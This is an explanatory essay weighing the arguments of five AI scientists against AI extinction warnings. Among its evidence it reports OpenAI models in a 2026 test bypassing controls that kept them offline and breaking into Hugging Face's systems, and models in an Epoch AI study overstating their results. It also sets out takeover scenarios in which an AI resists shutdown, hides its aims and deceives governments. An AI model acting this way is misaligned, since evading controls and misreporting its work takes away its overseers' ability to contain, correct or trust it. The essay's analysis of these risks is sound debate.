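# Why Schmidhuber, Brooks, Etzioni, Domingos and Mitchell Reject AI Extinction Warnings

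## The warnings and what the five scientists dispute

An extinction warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence could kill all or nearly all people and that this danger deserves priority now. Philosophers and a few computer scientists issued such warnings for years, but few people paid attention. Since 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies have joined them, as have Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers most responsible for the neural networks behind today's systems. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Rodney Brooks, Oren Etzioni, Pedro Domingos and Melanie Mitchell, who are also well known in the field, reject the warnings or object to the publicity they get. Their reasons differ and sometimes contradict one another.

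Most of the warnings rest on an argument that begins with companies building a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a system much better than the best humans in practically every field. They may get there quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each version is better at making the next. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, lags behind, so the system ends up with aims that nobody chose. Whatever those aims are, the system would be helped by pursuing instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any purpose, such as getting money and computing power or staying switched on. People who might switch it off are then in its way, and they cannot outwit it.

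Some people who sign the warnings worry more about a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen than about this route. Others prefer the term "existential risk" to "extinction" because it also covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a worldwide dictatorship that could never fall.

### Three warnings

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model and had been out for about a week. Such a halt, whether agreed to by companies or enforced by governments, is called a moratorium. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810 signatures. The Decoder, a news site about AI, highlighted the signatories Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio, Berkeley professor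 Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models.

The signatories raised concerns beyond extinction, asking whether to let machines flood public debate with propaganda and automate away jobs, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* reproduces their complaint that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race. Their request was narrow. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it did not want a general ban on AI research or the withdrawal of products already on the market.

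Hinton considered a pause unrealistic and did not sign the pause letter. He told CNN that if people in America stopped, people in China would not (Fortune, 2023). Two months after the letter, he was the first signatory of a much starker statement, so a missing signature on the pause letter is weak evidence about what someone thinks of the danger. According to CBS News, none of the major AI companies heeded the letter's call, and Musk was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

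That text came from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, on 30 May 2023. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence saying, in effect, that the world should give reducing the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories named no policy, date or probability. The organisers wanted something short that people with different views could all sign, partly so that experts who took the most severe risks seriously would know how many others did.

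Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the statement, as did Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Bill Gates and the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* notes that one large company, Meta, had no leader among the signatories. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the most prominent absentee.

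The third warning began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and was now quitting the AI industry altogether. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later, Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that the post had more than 150 million views.

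Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it a sham. He said researchers see the hazard and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and he thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone. On CNN he added that today's models frighten him less than the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes itself more intelligent.

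Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had signed the May 2023 statement, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, a personal estimate for which he gave no calculation. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

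Others followed. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects posts from current and former staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose views vary more than the title suggests. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that her peers commonly shared Coxon's view. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to put on literal extinction, but he thought humanity would need luck to avoid some kind of bad outcome. Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a longstanding AI safety researcher, saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Days later Amodei published an essay asking companies and governments to cooperate in pacing development. According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026),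 he wrote that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Coxon said that such events had helped prompt him to speak. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall found security specialists who saw the same break-ins as a faster version of a problem they already knew how to work on.

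Critics had much more to disagree with in the September posts than in the May 2023 statement, because several of the posts contained a number, a date or both.

### The five scientists

Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, became known for long short-term memory, a neural-network design. He and Sepp Hochreiter published it in 1997, and technology companies later used it for speech recognition and translation. His best-known remarks on extinction come from a May 2023 interview with the Guardian, days after Hinton left Google, in which he described the rise of AI as inevitable and nothing to fear.

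Brooks, an Australian roboticist who spent most of his career at MIT, argued in the 1980s that robots should respond directly to the world instead of planning from an internal model of it. He later co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In November 2014, weeks after Musk compared work on AI to summoning a demon, Brooks responded to such warnings with an essay titled *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat*.

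Etzioni built early programs that gathered facts from web pages and became the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory in Seattle. In 2016 he polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American learned society, on when superintelligence might arrive. He published the results in MIT Technology Review to rebut Bostrom.

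Domingos, of the University of Washington, is known among researchers for Markov logic networks, which combine logical rules with probabilities. He reached a general audience in 2015 with *The Master Algorithm*, a book about machine learning. In it, he told readers to relax and said there was zero chance that a machine running the ultimate learning algorithm would take over the world.

Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, writes that Mitchell has worked on AI and human cognition for four decades. She first became known for Copycat, a program that solves analogy puzzles made of letters. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and LeCun argued against Bengio and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, on whether AI research poses an existential threat.

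All five made these statements before the warnings of September 2026, Brooks by almost twelve years.

None of the five is among the signatories displayed under the Center for AI Safety's statement. Domingos mocked the pause letter on Twitter as an April Fools' joke released a few days early. Etzioni did, however, sign the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a letter supporting research on how to get the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls, as did Hinton, LeCun, Musk and Bostrom. In the same year he signed a call to ban offensive weapons that pick their targets beyond meaningful human control, according to the copy in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*.

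Schmidhuber says that he has signed letters on AI weapons, and the Future of Life Institute (2017) listed him among the signatories of one, a letter to the United Nations on autonomous weapons. Its organiser presented it as a way to prevent a dangerous arms race. Brooks, Domingos and Mitchell do not appear among the prominent names on the two letters of 2015, though each letter drew thousands of other signatures. Etzioni and Schmidhuber, at least, do not object in principle to scientists warning the public about AI, since they were willing to do so over weapons that armies could have within years.

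### Four claims that "dismissing the risk" runs together

A newspaper can report that all five "dismiss the risk" and leave its readers with no idea what any of them believes. The phrase covers at least four claims:

- Extinction by AI is impossible.
- Extinction by AI is possible but improbable.
- Extinction by AI is too distant a prospect to act on now.
- Whatever the probability, nobody should publicise extinction by AI as a priority.

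A person can hold one of these views without the others. Someone who finds Hubinger's figure absurdly high may still put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and consider that reason enough to sign the May 2023 statement, which contains no number. Someone else may expect machines to threaten humanity in two hundred years but see nothing useful to do about it today. Another person may take the danger seriously but think that public alarm makes matters worse or distracts from existing harms.

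Domingos comes closest to calling extinction by AI impossible, because he thinks computers have no will of their own. Schmidhuber thinks it unlikely because he expects very intelligent machines to have little interest in people. Brooks thinks the machines that could cause it are too far off to plan for. Etzioni also argues that they are far off, but he accepts that the danger may come and has proposed warning signs to watch for. Mitchell objects mainly to giving a speculative danger priority over the harm that AI does now. These are only their main arguments. Several of the five have used more than one of them, and Mitchell also doubts that superintelligence is near. LeCun and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, hold related views.

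Schmidhuber stands apart from the other four because he expects AI to surpass people, and has said for decades that he wants to build a machine cleverer than himself and then retire. He accepts the premise of Coxon and Hubinger that Brooks contests, but disagrees with them about what such machines would do. Evidence about the speed of progress is therefore directly relevant to Brooks's and Etzioni's arguments but hardly affects Schmidhuber's, which, like Domingos's, can be tested against evidence about what machines come to pursue.

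## Is dangerous AI too far off to matter?

Brooks and Etzioni think dangerous AI is too distant to prepare for now. Neither sets the argument out step by step, but it needs three premises:

- Superintelligence is decades away.
- AI will become dangerous gradually, so people will see the danger coming.
- When they see it coming, they will still have time to deal with it.

If people could count on a clear warning and enough time afterward to prepare, they could safely wait even if superintelligence were close. If it is far off, that alone does not justify waiting, because the preparations might take decades too.

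In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto* (August 2017), Brooks wrote that no AI with any grasp of what benevolence or malevolence means would exist in the next few decades. He criticised people who said that humanity must start taking precautions, and was more worried about humans using AI for malevolent purposes. Mitchell has argued only that forecasts of human-level AI tend to be overconfident. Schmidhuber expects machines to overtake people, so he cannot argue that dangerous AI is too far off to matter.

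### Etzioni's survey

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent 193 of its fellows an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf. Its only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the fellows thought we would achieve it. The definition explicitly includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) records 80 replies, a response rate of 41 percent.

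| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts regard AI as a threat to humanity. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni's survey had not asked whether AI was a threat. Russell had taken part in it and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about AI as evidence against the warnings. Bostrom had asked the most cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would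 turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

Etzioni published a short response in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he repeated that claims about risk should rest on data. He did not address the point about Russell's answer, though it invalidates his inference. The survey shows when 80 fellows expected superintelligence, and 60 of them did expect it eventually, but it contains no evidence about whether they thought it would be safe.

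The survey's first ten years ended in March 2026, or in September counting from Etzioni's article. The fellows were right that superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, would not arrive in that time. AI systems now outperform the best people at some tasks, but they are nowhere near doing so in practically every field. This barely supports Etzioni's side of the dispute, because Russell had also given a late date, and Bostrom thought the researchers in his own survey put too little weight on late dates. The next bracket runs from 2026 to 2041, and only six fellows chose it.

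### Why Brooks and Mitchell expect slow progress

In September 2017 Brooks published an essay on seven mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI. MIT Technology Review ran it as "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions". Some of the mistakes, such as overestimating a technology in the short run, apply to any forecast, but others are directly relevant to warnings about extinction.

One mistake Brooks describes is confusing performance with competence. He thinks that when people hear a machine has done some task, they assume it can do everything a human who did that task could do. If a person says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption but couldn't answer those questions. His example is dated, because current chatbots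 can answer them, but it is still easy to make the mistake with harder tasks.

Another mistake is to assume that exponential growth will continue. From 2003 to 2007 the storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes to 160. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPod that year had 128. Customers stopped caring about extra storage once the device could hold all their music. Other exponential trends run into physical limits, and some were never exponential in the first place. Brooks put AI in this last group because deep learning had taken thirty years to develop, nobody had predicted it, and no law determined when the next such advance would arrive.

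He also objected to people who attribute magical powers to a future AI. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, so nobody can state its limits, and he regards a claim that can never be refuted as faith. This objection is fair to some arguments, but a machine could be dangerous without unlimited powers. Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet survive only because people let them.

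Finally, Brooks thinks people underestimate how long it takes to put new technology to work. He pointed to factories, which still relied on a type of controller introduced in 1968. He called the story of an AI commandeering the world's resources to make paper clips a "nutty fantasy", because humans would be worrying about the physical wiring for decades. This is a good reason to expect slow economic change, but it is less reassuring about a model that can do damage over the internet, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

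Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blamed the field's cycles of optimism and disappointment partly on four fallacies:

- People take success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.
- They expect machines to find easy what people find easy, when walking down a crowded pavement has proved harder to automate than chess.
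- They describe programs with words like "learn" and "understand", and name tests after the abilities they hope to measure, and then take the words literally.
- They assume that intelligence can exist apart from a body.

Her paper is a warning about forecasts, and she did not rule out human-level AI.

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they have held up well, though he was "a little too optimistic". He had predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and would come from work already published. Large language models fit that description, but he admits that he had no idea it would be them and was lucky with the date.

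When his predictions were wrong, he had usually expected too much progress. He thought conversational agents that keep track of long-term context would be in use by 2025, and he hoped to have seen a laboratory robot carry a parcel from a van to inside a front door. But he underestimated how fast SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 launches, which grew by 38 percent a year for eight years.

Brooks's record is better evidence about physical machines, the main subject of his predictions, than about software. He expects no robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048, but he set no dates for AI that writes software or proves theorems, which matter far more to someone worried about recursive self-improvement. Most of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they can fail only if it happens sooner, and he scores them himself. In mid-2026, he settled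 seven more predictions early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, leaving 19 open. He judged six correct and one wrong, his prediction that suborbital tourist flights would take place more than once a week by 2026.

Brooks has not changed his mind about timing. In March 2025 he predicted that the dexterity of deployed humanoid robots would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he wrote that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software typically needs another twenty or more to spread, and that reshaping an economy takes over fifty years of use at scale. When a reader suggested that generative AI might shorten these periods, Brooks answered that people had made the "this time is different" mistake about each of his examples.

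### What AI could do by late 2026

The best-known evidence for fast progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It times skilled people on tasks, largely in software, then gives the same tasks to models and works out how long a task, in human time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. The length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

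Brooks's iPod example is a reason to hesitate before extrapolating METR's time horizon trend, though the trend itself does seem to be real. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The task lengths themselves were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, though perhaps only in fields like programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

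Ordinary work is messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. The extrapolated length of tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time was 33 times the length found at OpenAI and 41 times the length found at Google. If both figures kept doubling every 3.6 months, a gap that size would delay the forecasts by only about a year and a half. Naam's stronger point is that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026.

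The most striking result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude, as *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

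Models do much worse when they have to decide what is worth doing. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 percent, and both overstated their results. METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

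AI may still be speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a study of Anthropic in which METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. For that to happen, models would have to acquire research judgement soon or make up for lacking it by trying a great many ideas.

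Robots lag behind, as Brooks and Mitchell would expect. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success, but this was a proof of concept in a factory. In his mid-2026 review, Brooks still knew of no laboratory robot that could find its way around an ordinary cluttered home.

Mitchell seems right that things people find hard can be easy for machines, but this is little reassurance. Those things include advanced mathematics and a lot of programming, which an AI improving its own design needs more than physical dexterity. "Decades away" was a reasonable guess in 2017, but anyone who makes it now has to explain why models' poor judgement should last for decades when their weakness at mathematics did not.

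### Whether people would see it coming

Brooks's other main argument, which does not depend on dates, is that if people ever build superintelligent machines, they will already have lived with many lesser ones and adapted to them. He contrasts this with what he calls Hollywood scenarios, in which one astonishing machine appears in an otherwise unchanged world. In *Blade Runner*, for example, the detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot that is almost indistinguishable from a human. Brooks expects merely annoying machines to come first, then "really grumpy" ones, then belligerent ones that would still be less intelligent than any later machine that wanted to get rid of us.

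Some people who signed the warnings accept this. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023, and the headlines surprised him because he did not think AI posed a risk of extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he quotes Brooks's passage about grumpy machines and agrees that people will see new risks long before they arrive.

So far Brooks has been broadly right. The models that broke into Hugging Face were much worse than annoying but far from a threat to humanity. But Coxon and the security specialists drew different lessons from the episode. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make* (2017) offers climate change as a counterexample to Brooks, since most of its damage builds up unseen until it is everywhere. Brooks's sequence also assumes that a bad machine will behave badly where people can see it, but a machine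 that can hide its aims might not.

In a February 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, Etzioni proposed four "canaries", named after the birds that miners used to detect gas. Each was an ability whose appearance would indicate that superintelligence might be near. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the article in full.

**Formulating learning problems.** Etzioni thought machines could do only the last step of learning, the calculation, after people had framed the problem. A teenager who wants independence can frame the problem herself, by deciding to learn to drive, noticing that parallel parking is going badly and practising it. Today's agents plan and run experiments by themselves, but METR's and Epoch AI's results suggest that they are still poor at choosing which ones to run, so this warning sign has only partly appeared.

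**Self-driving cars.** Etzioni's test was human-level driving, including in unusual situations. Waymo's cars now meet it for safety in ordinary traffic, but not in unusual situations. Waymo calculates that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). But during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars facing dark traffic lights asked remote staff for confirmation faster than the staff could answer, and blocked junctions. In November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

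Etzioni's standard for an AI doctor was a system that could interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors at about the level of a human doctor. Reading scans does not count, because he knew that AI could already do that. Some of the best trial evidence is still about AI that helps read scans and leaves most of a doctor's job to people. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) found in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* that radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening, against 73.8 percent without it.

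**Conversation.** Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa could not answer. He wrote that it was hard to believe an AI was poised to take over the world when it could not work out what "it" referred to, and that a substantive dialogue on a rich topic would be a fourth canary. A reader of the LessWrong commentary noted that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had already raised the best score on such puzzles from 63 to 71 percent, while people scored about 92 percent. ChatGPT could hold a substantive dialogue less than three years after the article appeared.

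### Whether there would be time to act

Etzioni wrote that once a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never be allowed to do, but he didn't estimate how long either would take. The LessWrong critic found the claim of ample time inconsistent, because Etzioni had chosen the canaries as signs that superintelligence was near. The critic also compared his advice to funding disease control only after a local epidemic has begun to spread.

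A post on another forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, makes a better case for him, arguing that engineers would have to solve smaller versions of the safety problem before self-driving cars and AI doctors could come into general use. The writer adds that whether those solutions would work for much more capable systems is a separate question.

The conversation canary gives some idea of how people react to warning signs. The pause letter came a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and none of the major companies heeded it. A warning can therefore be public and widely discussed without changing what the companies do, though they might still respond to a worse sign. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a method for identifying early signs of transformative progress in AI and linking them to governance, a link that Etzioni's article left out.

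Russell argues that even if dangerous AI is far off, the right time to start preparing depends on how long the work takes as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to prepare. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and no one can do the same for AI, so the comparison favours Russell. But his point about preparation still holds. Hubinger said in September 2026 that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, so even the people doing the work cannot say how many years they need.

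In 2020, Etzioni also compared planning for improbable catastrophes to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the loss from being wrong is infinite. He said that such reasoning can justify anything. That would be a good answer to someone who put the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The LessWrong critic replied that human-level AI arriving soon was much more likely than a house fire, and people insure their houses.

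The strength of the case for waiting depends on the alternative. Brooks objected in 2017 to regulating what people in AI may build or even research, and a moratorium would require large, immediate sacrifices if he is right about the dates. Alignment research requires far smaller sacrifices and would be useful on almost any timetable. Etzioni signed the 2015 letter calling for research on making AI beneficial, a year before he published his survey.

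## Would a superintelligent machine have reason to harm people?

Even if Brooks and Etzioni are wrong and superintelligence arrives soon, it might be harmless. Schmidhuber thinks it would be too interested in other things to bother people. Mitchell thinks it would have too much sense to hurt them, while Domingos and Etzioni think it would pursue only the goals people gave it.

The more careful warnings don't assume that the machine is evil. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces answers in which the physicist Stephen Hawking said that the real risk was competence, not malice. He relied on the idea of instrumental goals, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had emphasised. A machine told to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, so it would have a reason to acquire them. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if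 it didn't fear death, because, as Russell puts it, "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead".

Instrumental goals are more dangerous the more single-mindedly a machine pursues its main goal. A machine that needs only a million digits, or that has other goals as well, has much less reason to take over the power grid.

### Schmidhuber and the ants

Schmidhuber told the Guardian in May 2023 that AI was nothing to fear, and he had been explaining why for years. He thinks beings are mostly interested in others like themselves, because those are the ones they can work with or compete against. He expects superintelligent AIs to be unlike people and to find most of the matter and energy they could use in space. He therefore expects them to deal with one another, spread through the galaxy and leave people alone.

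In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 interview, Schmidhuber said that politicians are interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs. He also said that people are cleverer than ants but do not set out to kill them, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he added that AIs would go wherever they could find material to build more and bigger AIs, which means outer space and not "our little tiny biosphere". When an audience member asked for reassuring words about losing control of AI, he said he did not exactly have any, but saw little reason to worry.

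Hawking had already used ants to make the opposite point. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without hating ants. Schmidhuber partly conceded this in The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). He answered "No" when asked whether people could die out like the Neanderthals, but acknowledged that humans have exterminated many species by accident, including some they never knew existed. Ants as a whole have survived, but they include thousands of species living almost everywhere, whereas humans are a single species that depends on farmland and a tolerable climate.

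He also told the newspaper that people should fear others who share their goals and have to fight them over those goals, and that this is why man's worst enemy is man. But beings with entirely different goals can still need the same resources. For example, a farmer who drains a river kills the dolphins in it, even though he and the dolphins want different things.

Schmidhuber's best defence is that space has far more resources than the Earth. He told Tian (2024), in *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. An AI civilisation would therefore give up very little by sparing the Earth, and even a slight concern for people would be enough to save them. But people would not be safe if the AIs were completely indifferent to them, because the AIs would start on Earth and would have to build their first mines and robot factories here.

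Schmidhuber sometimes predicts that AIs will be more than indifferent to people. He told The Hindu that they would be "very interested in us" until they understood life and civilisation. According to VoiceRank's summary of another interview, he expects AI scientists to be fascinated by their origins and to want to protect life. Protective AIs would be much better for people than indifferent ones, but he gives less reason to expect them. Biologists who are fascinated by frogs also dissect them, so curiosity alone would not keep people safe.

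### What Schmidhuber said in 2011

Schmidhuber was less reassuring in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), his answers to questions emailed by a member of LessWrong. He put the probability of badly made AI wiping people out at "low for the next few months". He thought it highly likely that within the next few decades an AI of about human level would improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence in hours or days. One reason was his design for a Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change would help it reach its goal.

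The questioner also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building a general one. Schmidhuber replied by quoting one of his papers, which called all attempts to ensure there would be only provably friendly AIs "doomed". He argued that once somebody publishes a practical recipe for self-improving AI, many users will give such AIs different goals, some of which will conflict with human ones. Physics and the supply of resources will determine which AIs multiply. The survivors will then decide which values count as good, because nobody else will be left to promote any.

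This is close to an argument for the warnings. If AIs compete for resources, those that are good at getting them will spread, and nothing in the process favours AIs that leave some for people. One LessWrong reader agreed with the prediction but was shocked that Schmidhuber had not added that whoever finds the recipe should keep it secret. Schmidhuber expects many AIs with different goals, which makes a takeover by a single machine less likely, but intense competition would penalise any AI that held back for our sake.

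He does think people can influence how AIs turn out. When Tian argued that humanity could not risk trial and error with general AI, he compared this to refusing to have children because one might become a serial killer. He thinks people should bring up AIs, like babies, to be friendly and responsible. Years earlier he had given The Hindu the example of parents punishing their children for burning ants with a lens, but he admitted that nobody can prove that a child cleverer than its parents will always do the right thing. The comparison's main weakness is that a badly brought-up superintelligence might threaten everybody, which one bad child cannot do.

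### Whether displacement would be bad

Schmidhuber accepts that machines will displace people as the most capable beings on Earth. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he said he had been trying since the 1980s to build something capable of replacing him. He called this the natural next step for mankind. People would no longer be the summit of creation, and he doubted that it was desirable for them to be. He said they should be delighted to help the universe towards greater complexity. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he said people could still "feel beauty in being part of this grander process".

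So he accepts displacement and denies that it is bad. He told The Hindu that extinction would not happen, and he has not said he would accept it, though some readers conclude that he would. His remarks lead to extinction only if we also assume that the cleverer machines would end up in control of the Earth and that people would not survive losing control. He has not endorsed the second assumption, though his only arguments against it are the ones above.

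Existential risk includes permanent and drastic losses as well as extinction, so Schmidhuber and the people issuing warnings may disagree about it even if they expect the same events. If AIs settle the galaxy "in a way where humans cannot follow", as he told Tian, someone who hoped that humanity would settle it will call that such a loss, while Schmidhuber calls it wonderful. No evidence about machines could resolve that disagreement, because it is about what is worth wanting.

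### Mitchell and the climate machine

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell imagined a superintelligent climate control system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decides that the best way is to reduce the human population to zero. In her New York Times essay *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, Mitchell (2019) used this example to illustrate what she saw as wrong with such fears.

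The machine's goal is to bring carbon dioxide down to about 280 parts per million. People burn fuel and clear forests, so a world without people would reach that level sooner, and nothing in the goal counts against killing them. But to kill everyone, the machine would have to keep its plan secret, deceive governments and foresee how billions of people would react, so it would have to understand people extremely well. It would then surely know that the people who gave it the job wanted a pleasant climate to live in.

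Brooks similarly argues that a program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals would understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answers that it may understand, but if its goal leaves out something people value, it can foresee the loss without regarding it as a problem. He cites Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

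Bengio likewise replies in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that an AI that understands what people want will not necessarily do it. A con artist, for example, needs to know what his victims hope for, and this knowledge makes him more dangerous to them.

This defeats the claim that understanding an instruction is enough, but Mitchell's essay goes further. She thinks human intelligence is a tightly integrated system whose emotions, desires and sense of self cannot easily be separated from the rest. In her view, a generally intelligent machine would develop its goals along with its other qualities as it lived among people, rather than have a goal inserted by somebody, and "common sense, values and social judgment" would temper its pursuit of them. She concludes that Russell's machine, which is supposed to have more general wisdom than any human yet lack common sense, is impossible because general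 intelligence cannot exist without these qualities.

Mitchell borrows an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". Neurons carry out complex calculations, but people can't use those calculations directly to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking program might have no better access to its hardware. Mitchell suspects that many supposed defects of human thought are also inseparable from general intelligence, though she says she can't prove it.

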